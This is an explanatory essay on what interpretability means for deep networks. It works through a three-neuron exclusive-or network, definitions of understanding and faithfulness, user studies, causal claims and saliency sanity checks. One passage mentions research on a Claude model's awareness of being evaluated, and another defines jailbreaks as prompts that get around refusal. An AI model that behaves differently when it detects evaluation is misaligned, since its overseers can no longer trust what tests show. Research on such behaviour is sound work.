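# What interpretability means for deep networks, and how sensitivity analysis differs from approximating a model

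## What is being interpreted, and a small network to test definitions on

In machine learning, interpretability is the property of a trained system that lets people understand how it reaches its outputs. It is also the name of the research field that tries to give systems this property when they lack it. Much of this research is on deep neural networks, the programs behind image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. Engineers choose a network's general design and collect examples, and an automatic process adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right often enough. Those numbers determine what the program does, and nobody writes out the procedure it follows. Researchers mostly agree that it would be good to interpret these networks, but they agree much less on what that would mean, and a network of three neurons is enough to show why.

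### Neurons, layers and weights

A network is built from neurons, also called units. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a neuron as a small calculation. The neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. The simplest commonly used non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Neurons that work side by side on the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs to the next layer. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers, and a deep network has many of them.

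The non-linear function makes stacking layers worthwhile, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum. The textbook example is exclusive or, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. Jurafsky and Martin retell Minsky and Papert's 1969 proof that a single perceptron, an early kind of neuron, cannot compute it. A perceptron gives 1 on one side of a straight line through the plane of inputs and 0 on the other, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1).

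Two layers are enough. The following network is the one that Jurafsky and Martin take over from an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, except that theirs applies a ReLU to the output as well, which makes no difference at the four inputs that matter:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)  
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)  
y = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
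| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four inputs are the corners of a square, and the last column is their exclusive or. The equations also give outputs away from the corners. For example, at (0.5, 0.5), h1 is 1, h2 is 0 and y is 1.

Somebody picked these weights by hand, but in a real network training sets them. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how the error on the examples depends on each weight, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can change separately: a neuron such as h2, a whole layer, an attention head (the part of a language model that carries information from one word to another), or a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted mix of several activations. The output y is one such mix, h1 − 2·h2, and it matches exclusive or at the four corners, although neither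 h1 nor h2 does so alone.

### Every weight known, and still no understanding

The main difficulty in interpreting a network remains even when all its parameters (its weights and biases) are known. Anyone can download the weights of some very large networks; Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported one such release in October. The exclusive-or network has only nine parameters, counting the two biases that are zero.

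Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that a few screens of code define a network that recognises objects, and that people who work with such code understand it. After training they also have every weight and elementary operation, which in one sense is a complete description. Yet neither they nor anyone they know feels that they grasp how the processing works. They can point to the weights, but they cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, still describe the behaviour of networks as opaque "despite complete knowledge of their low-level components".

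Part of the reason is size. ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned parameters and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations to classify a single image, according to *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field by Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018). Size would matter less if a network could be summarised briefly, but Lillicrap and Kording doubt that it can. They compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and the rules left out of any short list still matter a lot. They expect networks that recognise many kinds of object to be more like Go, because these networks learn from a world full of details that can't be summarised briefly. Engineers can shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs,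 but not readily below about 100,000 parameters, and Lillicrap and Kording judge the smaller versions no easier to understand.

This is an argument from examples, not a proof, as the paper more or less admits. The paper allows that someone may yet find an intermediate language in which a trained network has a compact description. If so, the weights already contain everything needed for that description, and only the vocabulary to express it is missing.

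Gilpin and colleagues distinguish two properties of an explanation. It is *complete* to the extent that it describes the system's operation accurately and lets people anticipate its behaviour in more situations, and *interpretable* to the extent that a person can understand it. Printing all of a computer program's operations and parameters always gives a perfectly complete explanation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes a formal version of this point. Under its definitions, a circuit (a part of a network that carries out some task) always has at least one interpretation, the circuit itself, which is "not very useful". This kind of explanation is good enough for the network with nine parameters, because its three lines of algebra are short enough to read and the table takes a minute to fill in. For a network with 50 million parameters, it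 would not help the reader understand how the network works.

### What people ask of a network

Some of the disagreement about interpretability comes from people asking different questions. One person wants to know why the network gave a particular output for one input, such as their own loan application, while another wants to know how the network behaves in general. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) calls explanations of individual predictions local and explanations of the whole network global. It treats the two as ends of a scale, with explanations of groups of similar inputs in between.

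The exclusive-or network shows how much local and global statements can differ. Switching x1 on raises the output from 0 to 1 if we start at (0, 0), but lowers it from 1 to 0 if we start at (0, 1). Both are correct local statements about x1. A global statement has to cover both cases, such as "the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, rises as the sum goes from 0 to 1, and falls once the sum passes 1." A statement between local and global is that the output equals the sum as long as the sum stays between 0 and 1. Lipton (2016) makes a related point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* about saliency maps, which mark the pixels to which an image classifier's output is most sensitive. He warns that these maps are local, so changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

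Gilpin and colleagues also distinguish between explaining a network's *processing* and explaining its *representation* of data. An explanation of processing answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and they compare it to the execution trace of an ordinary program. For the input (1, 1) the trace is short: the sum is 2, so h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, and y is 2 − 2 = 0. An explanation of representation describes what information the network contains, and they compare it to a program's data structures. In this network, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the hidden layer merges the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) into the single point h1 = 1, h2 = 0, which lets the output layer separate the cases with a straight line. So at the four corners the hidden layer encodes how many inputs are on but not which ones. A single trace would not reveal this, because one has to compare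 the activations for different inputs.

People also ask what each part of a network does. The answer can fall on either side of Gilpin and colleagues' distinction. We can describe the information h2 carries by saying that it is active only when both inputs are on, or describe its role in the processing by saying that it pulls the output down. The answer also depends on the size of the part. Gilpin and colleagues sort studies of representation by whether they examine whole layers, single units, or directions that combine several units. In ResNet, that is a choice between about 100 layers and the many channels inside each one.

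### Three answers about one network

Suppose someone hands over the three equations and asks for an interpretation. At least three answers suggest themselves, and all of them agree with the table:

- It computes exclusive or.
- If exactly one input is 1, answer 1.
- h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on.

"It computes exclusive or" is a global answer that describes only the network's outputs. It summarizes four rows in one name, which helps a reader who already knows the name. The same description fits a different network, with g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y = g1 + g2, because its outputs at the four corners are also 0, 1, 1, 0. But unlike the first network, this one has no cancellation at the output, and when exactly one input is on, its hidden values show which one.

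The rule "answer 1 if exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise" correctly predicts the network's output at the corners, and a person could apply it without having heard of exclusive or. But it doesn't describe how the network calculates that output, because no part of the network checks whether exactly one input is 1. The two disagree at (0.5, 0.5), where neither input is 1, so the rule gives 0 but the network gives 1.

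The statement "h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on" is about components. At (1, 1), h1 contributes 2 to the output and h2 contributes −2. The statement correctly describes how this network arrives at 0, but it would be false of the second network, with g1 and g2. It doesn't cover the other three input pairs, and it assumes that h1 and h2 are the right parts to talk about.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because the appropriate kind of description depends on one's purposes. It recommends that researchers state separately what they want to explain and what is supposed to explain it. The formal definitions in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* also allow more than one interpretation, since the same circuit gets a different one at a different level of abstraction. I take this to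 mean that researchers can choose which question to answer. The if-then rule still fails at (0.5, 0.5), unless whoever offers it restricts it to inputs of 0 and 1.

### One word, several ideas

Lipton found no shared definition of interpretability in the research literature of 2016. Papers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. His reading suggested that the term had no clear meaning, rather than one that everyone agreed on but nobody had written down. He concluded that interpretability is several distinct ideas, some of which conflict, and that anyone making a claim about it should specify a definition.

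The motives he found differ. Some authors wanted grounds for trusting a model, and others wanted hypotheses about causes, useful information for a human decision-maker, or a check on discrimination. On his account, all these motives involve a gap between the score that training improves and what people care about. He cites a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was accurate in the data because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered their risk.

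Interpretability methods also fall into two groups. Lipton separates *transparency*, which concerns how the model works, from *post-hoc explanation*, which concerns what else one can learn from a model after training. A system can allow post-hoc explanation without being transparent. For example, the reasons people give for their decisions are often informative, though nobody can inspect the mechanism in the brain that produced the decision. Humans are therefore interpretable only in the post-hoc sense.

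Ten years later, definitions of interpretability still differ. *GFGE* (2026), a framework meant to unify methods of explanation, separately defines the interpretability of data, of a model and of an explanation, post-hoc interpretability, and the explainability of a result. Its definition for models depends on how well an observer can understand the structures or mechanisms relevant to a question. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) instead makes interpretability primarily a feature of the model's form, regardless of its parameter values. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the exclusive-or network. Changing the weight −2 to −1.7 makes the output at (1, 1) 0.3 but leaves the form the same, so the network is equally interpretable under the physics definition. An observer may well find it harder to understand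 because the function it computes no longer has a familiar name, and it would then be less interpretable under GFGE's definition.

Interpretability can mean at least four things for a deep network. Many researchers mean human understanding, where a person can follow how the network gets from input to output. In the strictest version, called simulatability, the person can work through the whole calculation. A second meaning is truthfulness, which requires an explanation to describe correctly how the network computes its output, whether or not people find it clear. A third is fairness, where an explanation should let someone check whether a decision depends on something it shouldn't, such as race. Finally, an explanation can succeed or fail because of its partition, which is how it divides the inputs or the network's internals into parts before describing them.

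Researchers have two main ways to explain a trained network. They can fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate the network's outputs, and then interpret the surrogate instead of the network. Or they can change an input or a component of the network and measure how much the output changes. Ablation, for example, replaces an activation such as h2 with a fixed value like zero.

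## Interpretability as human understanding

People can download every weight of a network and still not understand it. If the weights describe the network completely, interpretability must have something to do with people. On this view, a network is interpretable to the extent that someone can understand it, or can use an explanation of it to do something they couldn't do otherwise. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a person can understand. It also proposes ways to test for interpretability, which researchers still use in user studies.

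### Why the definition mentions people

Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that some systems need no explanation. Nobody asks why a machine sent a letter to a particular postal district, because mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that the machine works. They argue that people want explanations when nobody has fully specified the problem. Engineers can't list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, and a bank's idea of fair lending may be too abstract to write into a program. This differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as uncertainty about a missile's position, which engineers can quantify and include in their calculations even though they can't do the same for a requirement nobody thought of.

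Someone who reads an explanation may notice the missing requirement. In Lipton's pneumonia case, people had to know how hospitals treat asthma patients to see the danger in acting on accurate predictions. An explanation nobody could follow would have been useless there, even if it were entirely true. This is probably the best argument for defining interpretability by human understanding. The definition also makes interpretability measurable, since researchers can give people an explanation, set them a task and count their mistakes.

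### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In an *application-grounded* evaluation, experts use the explanation in their actual work. For example, researchers check whether it helps doctors catch more errors when diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help at the same task. These studies give strong evidence, but they are expensive and take a lot of experts' time.

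A *human-grounded* evaluation replaces the real job with a simpler task that lay people can do. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Given the rule "answer 1 if exactly one input is 1" and the input (1, 0), they should predict that the exclusive-or network gives 1. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what change to the input would produce a different one. For the input (1, 1), changing either input to 0 would work. Later researchers use the name "counterfactual simulation" for a slightly different task, which *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes as predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original input, its output and the explanation.

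A *functionally-grounded* evaluation uses a formal property, such as the number of features in an explanation, as a proxy for quality, without involving people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this works best once experiments with people have shown that the type of model is understandable. They leave open which proxies suit which applications.

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the formulas researchers use to measure such properties. They define an explanation's complexity as the mental effort it takes to understand, but acknowledge that the formulas measure its size instead. They suggest checking these properties to pick out promising methods before running a user study. Which properties matter depends on the reader. A loan applicant will act on the features in the explanation, so it shouldn't list any that make no difference to the decision. A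 scientist studying protein interactions can rule out false leads, so may prefer a few of them to missing a real interaction. Time matters too, since a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have hours.

### Understanding the whole model, its parts or its training

Lipton distinguishes three senses in which a person could understand a model. The strictest is *simulatability*, which means that a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A large linear model can fail this test, although people often assume that linear models pass it and deep networks fail it. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products, so every step is easy. But with 10,000 inputs, the multiplications alone would take about 14 hours at five seconds each, while a person can work through the exclusive-or network in less than a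 minute.

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable in themselves, because a large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He concedes that "reasonable time" is subjective, although human limits restrict how far people can disagree about it. A large model may also need little work for each prediction. A decision tree may have thousands of nodes, but each prediction follows a single path from the root to a leaf, so a person might be able to trace any prediction without being able to survey the whole tree.

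*Decomposability* requires that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A model with obscure inputs fails this test, however simple its arithmetic. The weights of a linear model seem to pass, because each looks like a measure of how strongly one feature is associated with the output. But Lipton warns that these weights are fragile. For example, vaccination can be positively or negatively associated with flu risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. This is presumably because the people most at risk are also more likely to get vaccinated.

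*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, but they have no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Even exclusive or has no unique solution, since the network with h1 and h2 fits the four corners as well as the one with g1 and g2.

The exclusive-or network is simulatable, and it is also decomposable at the corners because h1 and h2 each have a simple description there. Lipton notes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, so requiring all three of a network holds it to a stricter standard than people apply to doctors or loan officers.

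### Interpretation as an operation on explanations

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that deep networks already have explanations, contrary to what many people who call for explainable networks assume. They argue that networks satisfy four accounts of explanation from the philosophy of science. In the oldest, which Hempel and Oppenheim proposed in 1948, one explains an event by deducing it from a law and some observed facts.

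Erasmus and colleagues' main example is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. Someone could explain one classification by deducing it from a list of every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule for choosing the most probable class. The list would be too long for anyone to take in, but its length wouldn't make the deduction invalid. They conclude that making a network more complex never makes its outputs less explainable.

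Complexity can make deep networks harder to understand. Understanding requires an explanation and also something that varies from person to person, which different philosophers describe as grasping the explanation or finding it intelligible. An engineer who built a network to read mammograms may understand an explanation of it that a radiologist doesn't. On this account, the supposed trade-off between a network's accuracy and its explainability is really between accuracy and understanding. Erasmus and colleagues therefore define interpretation as something people do to an explanation to get a more understandable one.

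A network can be interpreted in several ways. A *local* interpretation explains only some of the outputs. For the exclusive-or network, y = x1 + x2 gives the output when the sum of the inputs is between 0 and 1. This equation follows from the network's three equations and is easier to use. An *approximative* interpretation replaces the network's function f with a simpler function g whose outputs stay close, for instance by keeping the squared difference (f − g)² small across the inputs. An *isomorphic* interpretation keeps the structure but changes the form to one that the reader knows better. This can help because a reader may understand one statement but not an equivalent one, such as the same sentence in a foreign language.

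According to the theory, a complete printout of a network's parameters is unsatisfying because it is an explanation that nobody has interpreted yet. But the theory doesn't settle which explanations are easier to understand. Erasmus and colleagues say that this is partly a psychological question, and that nobody can judge whether an interpretation has succeeded without first deciding what makes explanations understandable. *GFGE* similarly treats the recipient's understanding as an empirical question, because people may not understand the information they are shown about a model.

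### The engineer's version

One response is to stop asking what understanding is and check whether the explanation was useful. Casper takes this position in *EIS II*, a post in the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He had defined an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but he then stopped caring about any particular definition. An engineer wants to find and fix problems, and measuring a model's accuracy or looking through its training data may work as well for this as tracing its neurons.

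Casper illustrates the point with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google image-recognition system misclassified black people as gorillas. In the parable, a researcher called Alice identifies neurons and weights that seem to be responsible and publishes a detailed hypothesis with five types of evidence. When someone edits the model accordingly, it starts classifying gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contain very few black people, and retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem. The parable shows how a careful account of a mechanism could be less useful than a look at the data, but it isn't evidence that Bob's approach usually works better, because Casper chose the ending. According to a reader's comment on the post, Google's actual solution, at least as of 2018, was to stop labelling anything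 as a gorilla.

In 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which had been trying to reverse-engineer networks, moved in a similar direction. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) announced that the team would work directly on safety problems and measure its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. It recommended starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after those had failed. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on a Claude model's awareness that it was being evaluated, in which simple steering (adding a chosen direction to the model's activations) had worked better than more complex methods. Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, summarised Nanda's view of the field's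 most ambitious vision as "probably dead".

Critics doubt that researchers can choose their work this way. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have foreseen how Newton's mechanics or Darwin's theory of evolution would change the world, so a demand for foreseeable usefulness would have excluded both. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that requiring researchers to beat simple baselines on a metric favours work that does so, whether or not it produces any understanding. This seems to describe the incentive correctly. Steering can change a model's behaviour without anyone understanding the model better. That would still be a success on the pragmatic view, but Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition requires an explanation that someone can understand.

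### Do explanations help people predict a model?

Earlier user studies mostly used images. This is a problem because people can often see for themselves what is in a picture, so a poor explanation does them little harm. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these studies. In one, Colin and colleagues (2022) had people learn from saliency maps and then predict a model's outputs. They found no clear link between how correct the maps were on standard metrics and how well people predicted.

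Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using artificial data. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Each graph was a random wiggle with one extra feature, a peak for class A or a valley for class B. A heatmap highlighted the part of the graph that determined the class, without showing which class. One group saw the highlight in the right place. For the other groups, Baer and colleagues shifted it so that it overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half of them right.

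| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Mean accuracy | Participants who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and accuracy did not differ meaningfully between 70% and 55%, perhaps because most people were already close to guessing. Correct explanations helped some people a lot and others hardly at all. With a fully correct highlight, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, while many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much a correct highlight helps compared with none. It also used a very simple decision rule and no trained network.

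In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested explanations from GPT-4, a now old language model. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions and explained its answers. Then 28 volunteers predicted how it would answer altered versions of the questions, first without the explanation and then with it. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy only rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 in each phase, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations helped people anticipate the model, but their results are much better evidence that explanations make people more confident. Part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the same questions a second time.

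The results varied with how the researchers changed the question. When the new version added background facts, the volunteers' accuracy was 76% without the explanation and 82% with it. When the new version reversed an assumption of the original, they did worse than random guessing both without the explanation (36%) and with it (40%). Their written reasons suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion that also applies to the new question. In other cases, volunteers relied on a plausible detail that didn't determine the model's answer, and some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one.

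Studies with people are hard to run at scale, so some researchers now have language models make the predictions. In Hong and Roth's experiments, explanations improved the language models' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for humans. On questions that both answered, the language model and the human made the same prediction only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can make these predictions without using the explanation. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of human understanding.

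Planting a fault is a more practical test than prediction. Experimenters damage a model in a known way and see whether an explanation helps people find the damage. Suppose someone changes the bias of h2 in the exclusive-or network from −1 to −1.5. At (1, 1), h2 is now 0.5 and the output is 2 − 1 = 1, so the network computes "or" instead of "exclusive or". Someone who knows the intended function can tell that something is wrong, and can tell where to look if they also know that h2 is supposed to cancel h1 when both inputs are on.

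Some older experiments put errors in the explanations instead. According to Baer and colleagues, Morrison and colleagues gave deliberately wrong explanations to people classifying birds with AI support, and Spitzer and colleagues did the same with architectural styles. The wrong explanations made people perform worse in both studies. But both measured how well people did the task with the AI, so people may have trusted bad advice without misunderstanding the model.

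### Persuasive explanations that are false

The main objection to defining interpretability by human understanding is that people can feel they understand a network when their beliefs about it are false. Both recent studies found signs of this. In Baer and colleagues' study, 37% of the people with the least correct highlights agreed that they understood how the AI worked, though their predictions were barely better than guessing. Among those with fully correct highlights, 59% agreed. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

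Defenders can reply that this is a reason to distrust ratings, and that a task with checkable answers already penalises false explanations, because people who rely on them will make wrong predictions. Baer and colleagues' results support this up to a point, since shifting the highlight by 30% removed most of the advantage over guessing. But of the 23 people who predicted best with fully correct highlights, only 12 named the right pattern afterwards. Nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some of these 11 may just have struggled to put the pattern into words, but good predictions didn't guarantee a correct account of what the AI was doing.

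The exclusive-or network shows why. The rule "answer 1 if exactly one input is 1" would get a perfect score in any study that tested only the four corners, but asking about (0.5, 0.5) would show that it is wrong. Testing more inputs doesn't always help. The explanation "the output is 1 minus the distance between the sum of the inputs and 1" gives the correct output whenever the sum isn't negative, so no prediction task on those inputs could penalise it, even though neither h1 nor h2 computes that distance. To penalise it, the task has to involve the components. If people had to predict the output at (1, 1) after someone sets h2 to zero, the distance formula wouldn't help them, but the statement that h2 cancels h1 would lead them to the right answer, 2.

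## Interpretability as truthfulness

Some researchers hold that an explanation must first be true of the network, whoever reads it, and that clarity comes second. They reason that people need a true belief about h2 to predict what happens when someone changes it.

### The case for putting truth first

People usually want an explanation so that they can act on it. If an engineer trying to repair the exclusive-or network with the planted fault in h2 believes that the network looks up its answers in a stored list, they will search for a wrong entry in a list that doesn't exist. This explanation may be easier to follow than the true one, and it fits every output of the undamaged network at the corners, but it doesn't help the engineer repair the fault.

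Unlike clarity, truth also doesn't depend on the reader. If a true explanation is too hard, someone can rewrite it in simpler terms, but making a false one clearer leaves it false. A false explanation probably can't give understanding at all. Doctors who blamed malaria on bad air had a clear theory that led to some good advice about marshes, but they didn't understand malaria.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that researchers often conflate. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces people, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They describe a judge who sees a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but misrepresents how the model reached it. The judge thinks she knows why the model made the prediction and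 may act on that belief. An absurd explanation would probably do less harm, because she would ignore it.

An explanation can help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words that supposedly most influenced a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with what the model relied on. Any correlation between how good explanations look and how often the model is right would have a similar effect.

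They conclude that nobody should test faithfulness by asking people to judge explanations, because people who could judge them would already understand the model. This is right for most large networks but too strong as a general rule. Researchers sometimes build a network whose workings they know, or plant a fault in one, and can then compare an explanation with the known answer. They also advise researchers not to mark down an explanation of a wrong prediction for differing from the reasons a person would give, and this holds in either case. If the model reached its answer for bad reasons, a faithful explanation has to report them.

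Contradictions between a model's explanations sometimes expose a problem without anyone looking inside the model, although consistent explanations could still all be false. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) found that networks that explain their own predictions in English can contradict themselves, for example by saying that an image contains a dog and that the same image doesn't. Either the explanations misdescribe how the network decides, or the network decides in a flawed way.

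### Same outputs, different calculations

An explanation can be right about a network's outputs and wrong about how the network calculates them. Compare the exclusive-or network with a lookup table, a program that stores four rows, finds the one that matches the input and returns the stored answer. The two programs agree at all four corners, but they respond differently when someone changes a part of them:

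| Input | Both programs, unchanged | Network with h1 set to zero | Lookup table with its entry for (0, 1) set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Setting h1 to zero changes three answers because the network uses h1 for all three, whereas changing one entry in the lookup table changes at most one. "It computes exclusive or" is true of both programs, but "h2 cancels h1 when both inputs are on" is true only of the network.

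Testing more inputs would distinguish these two programs, since the lookup table has no row for (0.5, 0.5). But other programs match the network on every input. One is the formula based on the distance between the sum and 1, with the added rule that the output is 0 for negative sums.

Many published tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the Model Assumption, and it conflicts with these examples. If it were true, a method that explained the network and the lookup table differently would be unfaithful, although a faithful method should explain them differently. The assumption does hold in one direction, because programs that give different outputs for the same input can't be doing the same calculation. A surrogate with low fidelity (poor agreement with the network's outputs) therefore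 can't be a fully correct account of the network, and even one with high fidelity may reach its outputs by a different calculation.

Gauderis and colleagues call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* when it gives the same outputs as the model. They use a definition from Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) to judge whether an explanation in the form of a step-by-step procedure is true of the model's calculation. Such an explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to a model over a given distribution of inputs to the extent that its intermediate values sᵢ at each layer i closely match the model's activations xᵢ.

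Suppose a procedure counts the inputs that are on, writes 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise, then subtracts twice the second number from the first. At the corners, its intermediate values are (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), which equal h1 and h2. The lookup table has no intermediate values, so it is only behaviourally faithful. At (0.5, 0.5) the procedure fails too, because neither input is on and the count is 0, while h1 is 1. A claim of faithfulness has to specify which inputs it covers.

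Matching activations can show that a network contains certain values, but not that later steps use them. Gauderis and colleagues therefore distinguish agreement on ordinary inputs from agreement when an experimenter intervenes on the network. They call an explanation causally faithful only if it agrees with the network under intervention.

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Causal claims differ in how much evidence they need. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal claims, in which evidence for a claim on one rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The paper's main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests.

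The lowest rung is *association*, where researchers record activations and outputs without changing anything. They may find that they can predict refusal from the activations at some layer. This shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer helps produce it. In the exclusive-or network, an observer would notice that the output is 0 at every corner where h2 is active.

The next step is *intervention*, in which researchers replace the activations with chosen values, let the rest of the calculation run, and see whether the model refuses more often. If it does, the change affects refusal on the prompts they tested. This doesn't show that they have found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. In the exclusive-or network, the intervention of setting h2 to zero raises the average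 output over the four corners from 0.5 to 1.

*Counterfactual* claims, at the top, concern a particular case, such as what change to a model's activations would have made it refuse a harmful prompt it complied with. In the small network, setting h2 to zero would have made the output 2 at (1, 1) but left it at 1 at (0, 1). The average doesn't show that the whole effect comes from a single input.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for a network that always gives the same output for the same input. An experimenter can run the same input again with h2 set to zero, whereas a doctor can't go back and withhold a treatment. Deciding what else to hold fixed is harder, and Joshi and colleagues also say that a counterfactual claim must specify this. In the exclusive-or network, only the output depends on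 h2. In a large network, later components may respond to the change and compensate for it, so the result depends on whether the experimenter holds them fixed.

### Claims that go further than their evidence

To see how often researchers overstate their results, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They compared the rung that each method could support with the rung that the wording suggested. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. This pilot study depended on assigning verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs, although some researchers use these verbs loosely. The result is better evidence of ambiguous wording than of false findings, and Joshi and colleagues interpret it that way too.

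A common mismatch is to report that a network uses some information when the evidence shows only that the information is decodable. Researchers usually test for decodability with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations. Take the other exclusive-or network, whose output is g1 + g2. When exactly one input is on, a probe could predict which one from g1 and g2 with perfect accuracy. It would still be wrong to report that the network uses this information to choose its answer, because swapping the values of g1 and g2 never changes their sum, so the output doesn't depend on which input is on.

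Another mismatch is to find a part that is enough to produce a behaviour and call it the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A model makes two internal copies of its input, A and B, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. With B set to zero, A alone still gives the right output for every input, so a researcher who tested only this might conclude that A is the mechanism. Another researcher who set only A to zero might conclude the same about B. Both would be wrong, even though their experiments were sound. Setting each copy to 1 in turn when the input is 0 would show that the output responds to both.

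### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

A simple way to check an interpretability method is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method gives much the same explanation as it did for the trained network, that explanation is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this on image classifiers. In one experiment they randomised the weights of a network trained on ImageNet in stages, from the output back to the input, and made new saliency maps at each stage. The plain gradient measures how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, and its maps changed as the weights did. Guided backpropagation is a variant that discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back to the pixels. Its maps did not change however much of the network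 was random, and they looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

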